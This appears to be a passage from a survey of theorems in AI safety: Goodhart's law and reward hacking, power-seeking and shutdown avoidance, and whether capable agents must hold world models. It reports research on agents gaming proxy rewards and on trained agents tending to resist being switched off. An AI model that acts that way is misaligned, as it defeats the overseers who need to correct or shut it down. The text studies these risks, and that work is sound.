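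Every system anyone builds technically meets the premise of a finite list, because a neural network stored in a fixed number of bits can express only finitely many policies. But this helps very little. A network can come close enough to the 45–55 mixture to make the proxy in the example hackable again. The theorem also shows only that some safe proxy exists. Its proof starts from the true reward and gradually changes it until two policies tie, so anyone who could use this method to construct a proxy would already have the true reward.

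The result is more useful when the system has few options. If a hospital's software can choose among five approved treatment plans, its designers can compare the plans directly and check that the proxy ranks them sensibly.

### Knowing when to stop

A less drastic restriction is to let the agent consider every policy but stop training before the true reward starts to fall. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues worked out when to stop in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In the space of visit counts, the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Training moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, this at first raises both. When the path hits a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

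Their rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward. Training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its steepest possible slope. Until then, every step improves every reward function within angle θ of the proxy, including the true one.

In the three-action example, the angle is about 16 degrees. An agent that starts by choosing at random learns to avoid the first action, and then takes the second 43 per cent of the time and the third 57 per cent. From there, the proxy gains only 0.35 per unit of distance, which is below the rule's limit of 0.41, so training stops with a true reward of 1.57. Further training would have raised it to 2. The rule requires stopping here because the true reward function could be a different one at the same angle, such as one that gives the three actions 0, 1.77 and 1.69, which would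 make the second action best.

Jacek Karwowski and his colleagues found a similar loss in small simulated environments. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but the average loss of reward was between 10 and 44 per cent, depending on the environment.

The result assumes that the angle between the true reward and the proxy is at most θ. Developers may be able to estimate this limit if experts can judge the true reward directly, or if the proxy comes from a learning method with known accuracy. But the angle also depends on the environment, so an estimate made in one setting may be wrong in another. For a future system in unfamiliar settings, developers would mostly be guessing θ. If the real angle is larger than θ, the agent may do as badly as one trained without the rule.

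### Staying close to a known policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the observation that people choose proxies that work well for ordinary behaviour. In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate a stream of human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, a higher average speed usually comes with shorter journeys. But cars trained to maximise average speed block the motorway's entrances, so traffic already on the motorway flows freely while everyone else waits.

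They therefore compare each new policy with a *base policy*, such as normal human driving. The proxy has to be correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking means ending up with less true reward than the base policy gets. This definition is more forgiving than Skalse and colleagues', since it ignores small losses along the way. It also allows a positive guarantee. Let P and G be the gains in proxy and true reward over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations under that policy, and let r be the correlation. Then

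G ≥ (1/r) × [P − √((1 − r²) × D)],

where D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's visits have moved from the base policy's. If the situations and actions that the new policy meets are on average twice as common as they were before, D is 1.

Suppose that r = 0.8, D = 1 and the proxy has risen by 0.9 standard deviations. The true reward must then have risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If r is only 0.4, the bound is negative, and the true reward may have fallen. Cassidy Laidlaw and his colleagues propose training the agent on its proxy reward minus a penalty for divergence. In their experiments this beat both the base policy and training on the proxy alone:

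| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

The numbers are true rewards, so higher is better. They somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because the table gives the result for the best penalty strength, which developers could identify only by measuring the true reward.

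This premise is easier to check than most, since the base policy exists before training starts. People can sample its behaviour, judge how good it is and compute the correlation. But the guarantee weakens quickly when an agent does anything new. If the new policy does something once in a hundred steps that the base policy did once in a million, this alone adds about 100 to D. With r = 0.8, the proxy would then have to rise by more than 6 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. If the base policy never did it, there is no guarantee. The theorem can therefore cover future systems that are modest improvements on trusted ones, but it offers little for systems that people want because they can do things no earlier system could.

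Later work builds on the same definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, an agent optimal for a repaired proxy does at least as well as the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops a training method designed to be more robust.

### How large the proxy's errors can get

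Chatbot developers already penalise departures from a base model. They have people compare answers, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then train the chatbot on the reward model's scores. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under the new model and under the base model. The logarithm makes this penalty grow much more slowly than the chi-squared divergence when a rare output becomes common.

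Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this penalty can work depends on how often the proxy makes enormous errors. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the chance of one exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates an answer by more than x points is 1/x³. The base model then overrates by more than 10,000 points only once in a trillion answers. A chatbot that gives such answers one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward for a KL divergence of only 0.02. If it instead gives answers overrated by more than a million points one time in 100,000, it gains just as much for a divergence of 0.0003. The proxy reward can therefore be as high as we like while the penalty is negligible and the chatbot is no more useful than before.

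Thomas Kwa and his colleagues also prove a positive theorem. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the expected true quality grow without limit. Independence is a strong requirement, and they think that real reward models violate it. For example, suppose a reward model scores the best and worst answers perfectly and makes errors only on mediocre ones. Even if those errors are light-tailed and average out to zero, an agent that picks answers with ever higher scores will end up with mediocre ones.

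Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, and the scores looked light-tailed. But samples contain few extreme cases, and there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of the length they searched. Results for two small models also don't carry over to later ones. Designers can guarantee light-tailed scores for any system, including one not yet built, by capping the reward. This rules out enormous errors, but it doesn't make the remaining ones independent of quality. A cap can also distort the goal, since a trading system's capped reward would be the same for a large loss and a ruinous one.

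El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise found that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence and found a case in which a lighter tail makes the outcome worse. In that case, large errors tend to occur where the true goal is low, and the expected goal falls like 1/m^(b−1) as the agent demands a higher score m, where a larger b means a lighter tail. Doubling m cuts the expected goal to a quarter if b is 3 and to a sixteenth if b is 5.

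### Whether anyone can find the breaking point in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a pessimistic conclusion from this work in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. A trained system never fully satisfies its formal objective, because data and computing are limited, and the objective never fully captures what its developers want. Since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy between it and the objective. They infer that the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful "cannot be located ex ante", and they call for a principled limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI, which could mean stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or restricting the size of the model.

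*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports the case for a limit. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough, a proxy with any given amount of information can improve on present performance.

Results like these describe the worst case, which may be unlikely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any limit on a proxy's error, however small, some proxy within that limit is catastrophic. The proof constructs one whose only error is to give a high score to a tiny region around the worst possible outcome. This resembles the rigged environments that Leike and Hutter used against AIXI, and the paper calls the construction "not particularly natural". Still, the result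 suggests checking the proxy on the very worst outcomes as well as on typical ones.

Maier and colleagues' remedy also has a problem, because developers who know nothing about where the breaking point is can't tell whether a given limit leaves a margin. To choose a limit, they need some bound on the proxy's error, such as the angle in Karwowski and colleagues' rule or the correlation in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem. With such a bound, they can stop before the breaking point without knowing exactly where it is.

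The strongest reply is that developers don't have to predict when a proxy will fail if they can detect the failure. They can measure the true reward on a sample of behaviour during training and return to an earlier version when it falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some theoretical support, arguing that under general conditions the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. The paper assumes only that the true reward is bounded, which seems too weak to guarantee this. If the true reward goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and up to 1 again as the proxy score rises, an agent that moves through those scores in order will pass two turning points. Still, developers who stop when the true reward first falls miss only the later gains.

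This reply works when the decline is visible and the damage is reversible. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising, so the measurements would have to be frequent. They would also have to be accurate. In their chatbot experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, and found that an agent could hack that model too with enough optimisation. Using a measurement only to decide when to stop puts less optimisation pressure on it than training on it directly, but the measurement is still a proxy.

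## Power-seeking theorems

Developers can recover from a badly chosen proxy if the trained agent lets them switch it off and start again. Many AI safety researchers expect capable agents to resist being switched off. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Nick Bostrom in 2012, that agents with very different goals would want some of the same things as means to those goals, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping their options open. A robot that fetches coffee and a program that proves theorems can both achieve more if nobody turns them off. Bostrom called this idea *instrumental convergence*. If it is true, people can predict something about an agent without knowing its goals, and several theorists have tried to prove it.

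### Counting final states

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to one final state, in which it is shut down. Right leads to a choice between two other final states. We draw the rewards for the three states independently from the same continuous distribution, and the agent goes to the state with the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is best with probability 2/3. If right leads to 99 final states, that probability rises to 99/100. The agent usually avoids shutdown only because more of the final states are on the right.

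Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, extended this argument to Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. These have a finite number of states, each with a reward, and the agent's actions determine the chances of moving from one state to another. The paper defines a state's *power* as the reward an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, a state with a choice of two final states has 2/3, and one with a choice of 99 has 0.99.

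Their main theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward over the long run, so only where they end up matters. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run outcomes the agent can bring about, where an outcome may be a final state or a cycle that the agent repeats forever. The symmetry condition requires D to contain a copy of D′, meaning that swapping some states in pairs turns every outcome in D′ into an outcome in D. The states involved also mustn't appear in the agent's other worthwhile outcomes. If both conditions hold, then for most reward functions, D is at least as likely as D′ to contain the best outcome. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, so the result applies whenever the agent could instead settle permanently in either of two other states.

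There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Alexander Turner and his colleagues take one reward function, rearrange its values among the states in every possible way, and count how many rearrangements favour each set. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, there are six:

| Shutdown | Right, first state | Right, second state | Agent that wants the most | Agent that wants the least |
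|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left | right |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left | right |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right | left |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right | left |

An agent that maximizes reward goes right under four of the six rearrangements of its reward function. The theorem holds for every starting reward function, so it doesn't depend on which sets of reward values are common. But the count weights all rearrangements equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

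The symmetry condition excludes some cases that look similar. If a coin toss, rather than the agent, decides between the two states on the right, the right branch contains no copy of the left one. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent then goes right only half the time. An optimal agent also doesn't always seek power in the formal sense. In one of the paper's examples, one path leads to a junction from which the agent can reach three final states, and another leads more directly to two of the three. The junction has more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is a detour unless the third state is the best, so the agent goes there only a third of the time.

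### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Trained systems are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a much weaker premise. Their theorem covers any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a training algorithm that takes a reward function and produces an agent. Let A be shutdown and B the set of alternatives. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B in n ways if every setting that makes it choose A can be rearranged into n settings that make it choose B, with no repeats even across different starting settings. The settings that lead to B therefore outnumber those that lead to A by at least n to one.

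The last column of the table shows how little the premise requires. An agent that always picks the *worst* outcome also avoids shutdown in four cases out of six. An agent that picks a final state at random satisfies the premise too, since it is more likely to end in the larger set under any setting. The premise excludes only procedures that can't be redirected, such as one that always goes left.

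The theorem now covers clever, foolish and random agents, but its conclusion has less to do with seeking anything. For the random agent, "tends to seek power" means only that most of the outcomes lie on the right. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the tendency is still a fact about the space of possible goals, not about any fixed agent. An agent that someone has built has one setting, and the theorem is compatible with anything that agent does. The theorem does rule out a procedure that people can redirect in this way but that accepts shutdown under most rearrangements of its settings.

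Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training algorithms will be more retargetable, because people want algorithms that they can direct at many different tasks. They illustrate this with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An early algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room under any of the rewards they considered, so changing the reward couldn't send it elsewhere. A later one, Go-Explore, explores far more of the game and is probably much easier to redirect. They think the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 were safe to train because they couldn't learn the complicated actions needed to stay switched on, not because they had no incentive to stay on. If so, the good behaviour of weak agents is poor evidence of how strong ones will behave.

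### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for what an agent learns. They assume that training gives the agent a goal under which its behaviour in training was optimal. Many goals usually meet this condition. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" fitted the training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

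Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar then consider an agent that can choose to shut down in a new situation:

1. Neither the new situation nor any state the agent can reach from it occurred in training. Shutting down gives one last reward, whereas the agent can return to some of the other states again and again.
2. Take any goal that fits the training and makes shutdown the best choice. Under this goal, shutdown must have a higher reward than any state the agent could revisit often enough.
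3. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states. Nothing changes in the states the agent saw in training, so the new goal fits the training just as well.
4. The agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly, so it avoids shutdown.
5. If there are n such states, there are n swaps, and at least n in every n + 1 goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown (ignoring ties).

With nine such states, the share is 90 per cent. This share depends on the agent's patience, because a state counts only if the discounted number of visits to it is more than one. For an agent that values each step's reward 10 per cent less than the previous step's, a state counts if the agent can reach it within 22 steps and stay there permanently.

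The proof also assumes that no reward is negative. Without this, the conclusion could reverse, because an agent that loses points at every step does best to stop. The more doubtful assumptions are that the agent's goal is a random draw from all the goals that fit its training, and that the new situation has no connection with training. Together they imply that training teaches the agent nothing about shutdown in new situations. CoinRun is evidence against a random draw. Countless arbitrary goals would have fit the training, such as reaching a particular spot in a level the agent had never seen, but the agent learned one with a simple connection to what it had been doing. If developers train a neural network to accept shutdown in thousands of situations, it will probably carry some of that over to the next one, though nobody can yet say how much.

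### Whether real goals resemble random ones

Turner came to think people were reading too much into the theorems. In a May 2023 note on his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he called it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that the original theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal, although a trained agent may not adopt it. He considers the 2022 theorem more realistic because it treats the reward only as an input to a training process. But that theorem still counts rearranged inputs, and developers don't choose rewards by rearranging values among states.

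Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether advanced systems will have such crude goals. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about how an agent would act with real power, but it suggests that models trained on human writing start with goals that are far from random.

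David Thorstad also objects that the conclusion is too weak to support the claim that AI will disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A theorem would therefore have to show that agents will pursue power almost regardless of the harm to others. A proof that an agent prefers 99 final states to one doesn't show this, because it doesn't cover how the agent would treat anyone else.

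People who worry about power-seeking can reply that their concern doesn't depend on goals being random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers will try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Since a mistake could do enormous harm, even a modest chance that a learned goal is nearly arbitrary would matter. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but the theorems don't establish how large that chance is.

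### What counts as an option

The counts also depend on whether the agent responds to rewards for actions or for outcomes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose it will die unless it immediately climbs down a ladder. If it responds to rewards for its first action, at least four times as many rearrangements make it choose one of the other four actions, and die, as make it climb down. If it responds to rewards for what is on the screen 1,000 steps later, most rearrangements make it climb down, because it can reach far more screens alive than dead. Turner and Tadepalli recognise both results but consider the second more relevant, since people want to direct agents towards outcomes rather than particular button presses.

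Even if we count only outcomes, we have to decide how finely to divide them. A finer division changes the odds only if it multiplies the outcomes on one side by more than on the other. Suppose the agent can leave one of 99 messages on a screen before it shuts down, and we treat each message as a separate final state. If only shutdown allows a message, it has 99 final states, as many as the right branch, and the bias disappears. If an agent that goes right can leave a message too, as it presumably can, the right branch has 99 × 99 = 9,801 final states and the odds are 99 to one again. Either way, the finer division makes the assumption about goals stranger, because rearranging rewards at this level treats a strong desire to leave one particular message as no less likely than a desire to keep running.

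### Gallow's three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, has random desires, so she is no more likely to prefer one world than another. He lets her care about how she reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For example, if she loves calculating the digits of π, she may not want to stop in order to conquer anyone.

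If Sia faces a single choice between two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever they are, even if one would make her a billionaire. With n acts to choose from, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being her favourite, so we can never rule one out. Gallow finds only three biases: Sia somewhat prefers acts that leave less to chance, in many cases she prefers to keep her present desires, and she prefers acts that give her more choices later.

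The third is the two-branch result again, but Gallow doubts that it amounts to a desire for power or survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option and end the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If there are at most ten rounds, she has eleven possible plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. If she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, the bias towards later choices pushes her to play, though she would have only about a 16 per cent chance of surviving all ten rounds. The second bias is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

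Gallow's result is weaker than Bostrom's claim but doesn't contradict Turner's theorem. Gallow and Turner agree that an agent with random goals will probably choose the branch with more outcomes, but they differ over whether seizing resources or eliminating humans is such a branch. Gallow notes that a world without people might offer an agent fewer decisions, because other people force decisions on us. Turner's theorem can't settle this, because it applies only after someone has described the real situation as a set of states.

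### When power predicts choice

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a definition of power that would predict choices with as few assumptions as possible. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which the coherence theorems don't establish for every advanced system. He also assumes that its utility function is drawn at random, in a way that treats all outcomes alike. He defines a position as the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from it.

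If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival usually meets this condition, since an agent that survives can do nothing and get roughly what it would have got by dying. If the first position extends the other's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some risk to reach it. These results are close to tautologies, and real choices rarely satisfy their premises, because most acts close off some possibilities while opening others.

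Christian Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares two kinds of control over, for example, ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 25 per cent, leaving the others at about 8 per cent each. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 0.92 in the second. An agent that cares about only one outcome gets 0.11 in the first and 0.25 in the second. So even if we know that an agent is equally likely to favour any of the outcomes, we can't predict which position it will choose without knowing whether it is easy or hard to please.

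The ambiguity matters less as the available power becomes more extreme. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could get the best possible result, whatever its goals. If AI agents have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, most randomly chosen goals will favour seeking it, unless the agent is already doing well or would lose a lot by trying. Tarsney thinks the theorems may be relatively uninformative if agents instead face many competing powers, and a bid for control is risky and rules out a quiet life.

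### How much training would have to change

The theorems give a default prediction for an unknown system. If its training does nothing to favour shutdown over the other outcomes it can choose, it will probably avoid shutdown, and the more outcomes it can choose, the higher the probability. We can use the two-branch example to work out what it would take to overcome this. Suppose going right leads to n final states, each equally likely to be the agent's favourite, and training makes shutdown w times as likely as any one of them to be the favourite. The agent then accepts shutdown with probability

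w / (w + n).

If w = 1, this is the original result. For the agent to accept shutdown 99 per cent of the time when there are 99 alternatives, w must be 9,801. With ten times as many alternatives, w must be ten times as large.

The most useful additional fact about a training method would therefore be whether w grows along with n as agents become able to do more. If training makes shutdown just one of many attractive outcomes, w may stay fixed while n grows, and an agent that accepted shutdown when it was weak will refuse when it is strong. If training makes the agent put human control ahead of everything else, as the weights in Nayebi's scheme would, the number of alternatives stops mattering. Researchers could test this by training many agents with the same method, offering them shutdown in situations unlike their training, and checking whether they refuse more often as the number of alternatives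 grows. The results would apply only to the methods and range of abilities tested, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment as agents improved.

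## Theorems that capable agents must have world models

Theorists use the power-seeking theorems to try to predict what capable agents will do without knowing the agents' goals. Others have asked what such agents must know. A *world model* is a representation that predicts how an environment responds to actions. Designers build explicit world models into some agents, but in 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need one, because the world is its own best model and an agent can observe it and react. If Brooks was wrong and every capable agent must have a world model, we already know something about capable agents that nobody has built yet.

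### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. They thought this would reassure engineers who begin by building a model, and would tell neuroscientists what to look for in the brain. The paper has over 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, but people still dispute what it shows.

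Roger Conant and Ross Ashby consider a regulator, such as an airport's control tower, that responds to the state of a system, such as the positions of the aircraft. The state and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. They call regulation successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy. An outcome that goes either way half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, one that goes the same way 90 per cent of the time has 0.47 bits, and a constant outcome has 0. The proof has four steps:

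1. Suppose that in some state, the best regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B.
2. If it always aimed for whichever of the two is more common overall, the outcomes would vary less, so it wasn't the best regulator after all.
3. In any given state, then, all the actions that the best regulator takes lead to the same outcome.
4. It can drop all but one of these actions without affecting the outcome. What remains is a regulator with exactly one action for each state.

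Conant and Ashby count this simplified regulator as a model because its actions are "the system's actions as seen through a mapping". But the mapping may discard all information about the system. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf course that slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest good regulator holds the putter at a fixed angle, such as 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. It still counts as a model of the hole's location, because it has exactly one action for each location. The measure of success is also strange, because it depends only on how constant the outcome is, so an airport where every plane crashes would score perfectly.

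The theorem therefore shows little more than that a good regulator doesn't need to act at random. Conant and Ashby partly anticipated this complaint, admitting that adjusting the definitions could make almost any claim about models true, including their own title.

Control theorists later proved stricter results, known as the internal model principle, which require the controller to have a different state for each state of the outside system. A fixed putter no longer qualifies, but Imran Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension spring does. The spring has a different length for each height of the ground beneath the wheel, yet it has no internal model of the terrain. He thinks a real model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour.

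### Memory and a choice of games

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) repaired the theorem by giving the regulator a memory and making it prepare for many possible tasks. The regulator receives information twice. It stores whatever it will need from the first piece, using as little memory as possible. The second piece determines which "game" it is playing, meaning which decision it faces and what counts as success.

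For example, suppose an agent looks at the evening sky, leaves itself a note, and learns in the morning what it has to decide. One kind of sky implies a 30 per cent chance of rain and another 40 per cent. If the agent will only ever have to decide whether to take an umbrella, which is worthwhile above 50 per cent, a note reading "no umbrella" is enough for both skies. If it might also be offered a bet on rain that is worth taking above 35 per cent, the note has to distinguish them. If it might be offered a bet on rain at any odds, the note has to give the exact probability. The note must also be as short as possible, so it can't distinguish between two skies that imply the same probability.

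John Wentworth proved the general version. He assumes that for any two different probability distributions over the system's states, the best play differs in at least one game. The smallest memory that allows optimal play then contains exactly the agent's distribution over those states given its observations, though it can be encoded in any way. Such a distribution is much closer to what people mean by a model.

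However, the premises are demanding. The agent must play every game optimally, with no allowance for small errors, and must store nothing it doesn't need. An agent with spare memory could instead store a photograph of the sky and later work out the chance of rain, if it turned out to matter.

### Learning from where an agent switches

A thermostat keeps a room warm without any model of the room. Levine considers a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder. An agent that kept succeeding after changes like this would have to keep track of what causes what.

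Richens and Everitt (2024) turned this idea into a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They describe an environment by a *causal model*, which has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. An *intervention* changes a variable from outside, for instance by fixing its value. Testers apply either a single intervention or a *mixture*, which picks an intervention at random with odds they set. They tell the agent which intervention or mixture they are using, and the agent makes one decision.

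Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that if an agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of interventions, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. For small δ, the model's errors grow in proportion to δ, and the model is exact if δ is 0.

Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments and its utility is the number of patients cured. Treatment 2 always cures half of patients. Treatment 1 cures 80 per cent if a hidden factor is present and 20 per cent if not. If the factor is present with probability α, treatment 1 cures a share

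0.8α + 0.2(1 − α) = 0.2 + 0.6α.

This exceeds 0.5 when α is above 0.5, so a good agent switches from treatment 2 to treatment 1 at that point. Testers who don't know the cure rates can learn something about them by varying α and seeing where the agent switches. Let a and b be the cure rates of treatment 1 with and without the factor, and c the cure rate of treatment 2. A switch at 0.5 implies that 0.5a + 0.5b = c. The true rates satisfy this equation, but so do others, such as a = 90%, b = 10% and c = 50%.

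The testers need more interventions to find the individual rates:

1. With probability q, they give the agent a patient who has the factor and for whom treatment 2 is certain to fail. Otherwise, they give it a patient for whom treatment 1 is certain to fail and treatment 2 is certain to work. The agent knows q but not which patient it has.
2. Treatment 1 now works with probability aq, and treatment 2 with probability 1 − q.
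3. The testers raise q from 0 until the agent switches to treatment 1. At that point aq = 1 − q, so a = (1 − q)/q.
4. A good agent switches at q = 5/9, which gives a = 0.8.
5. The testers repeat this with patients who lack the factor. The agent switches at q = 5/6, which gives b = 0.2.

Since a and b differ, the factor must affect whether treatment 1 works, so the testers have also found part of the causal graph. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If its regret can reach one cure per 100 patients, the estimate of a could be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.82. If its regret can reach one cure per 10 patients, the range is 0.64 to 1.

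Richens and Everitt exclude cases like the golf course by assuming that no single decision is best in every possible environment. They also have to exclude some finely tuned environments. For example, if a variable changes how widely results vary but not their average, it never affects the best decision, so its effect can't be inferred from an agent's decisions. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can use it to work out low-regret decisions.

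### Agents that chain goals together

The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the variables its utility depends on, which excludes most robots and software agents. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that act repeatedly. The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. The agent is given goals that are sequences of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. Its failure rate is at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance.

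The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches. Suppose a robot has a 0.7 probability of succeeding each time it tries to pick up a cup. The testers give it a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button, try to pick up the cup ten times, and succeed at most k times. Or it can press a blue button, try ten times, and succeed more than k times. Every attempt uses the same movement, so the robot can't fail on purpose. If k is 6, the chance of more than k successes is 65 per cent, and a good robot presses blue. If k is 7, the chance falls to 38 per cent, and it presses red. The switch at 7 out of 10 shows that the probability of success is about 0.7.

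If p is the true probability of some transition between states, and the agent can handle chains of n sub-goals, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For p = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error bound is 0.1 with chains of 51 sub-goals. The bound shrinks like 1/√n, so reducing it to 0.01 requires chains of 5,001. If the agent is only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best possible agent, a bound of 0.1 requires chains of 501.

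The bound is much less informative about rare events. If p is one in a thousand, the bound for a perfect agent with 51 sub-goals is about 0.006, or about six times p. The bound falls to p only with chains of about 2,000 sub-goals. An agent could therefore be very capable by this standard and have no information about rare accidents.

Levine notes that the error shrinks at this rate even for agents that usually fail, but this assumes that the agent doesn't randomise. A robot that tosses a coin to choose a button, and then does its best, succeeds exactly half the time. That is always at least half the best achievable chance, so its failure rate is at most 0.5, but its choice of button reveals nothing about p. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below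 0.5. For example, if one button offers a 90 per cent chance of success and the other 10 per cent, an agent with δ = 0.1 must press the better one at least 89 per cent of the time. Testers can detect this preference by repeating the question. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so the stricter condition, that δ is below 0.5, applies to them. Cifuentes also covers agents that see only part of their environment.

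Agents that plan only one step ahead, by contrast, might have a world model but don't need one. Richens and colleagues proved that even if an agent is optimal at every goal it must achieve with its next action, its behaviour puts no useful bound on any transition probability. For instance, to open a door at the next step, an agent only has to know which of two handles is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the chances are 99 and 98 per cent or 2 and 1 per cent. Someone who wants an AI to know as little as possible about its surroundings therefore has a reason to give it only one-step tasks.

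This applies only while the environment stays the same. The agent in the treatment example also makes just one decision, but testers can learn the cure rates by comparing its options with odds they set themselves. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changed environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If a greenhouse's temperature and humidity always change together, a robot can plan well without knowing which affects the other, but it needs to know once someone installs a dehumidifier.

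### What testers must already know

Unlike the good regulator theorem, these results rule out an important possibility, that an agent could succeed at a wide range of tasks without its behaviour reflecting how its environment works. They resemble the equation linking a lamp to an agent's button presses, but on a much larger scale. If an AI's human overseers are part of its environment, designers can't expect it to be good at every long-term goal there without its behaviour encoding how those people respond.

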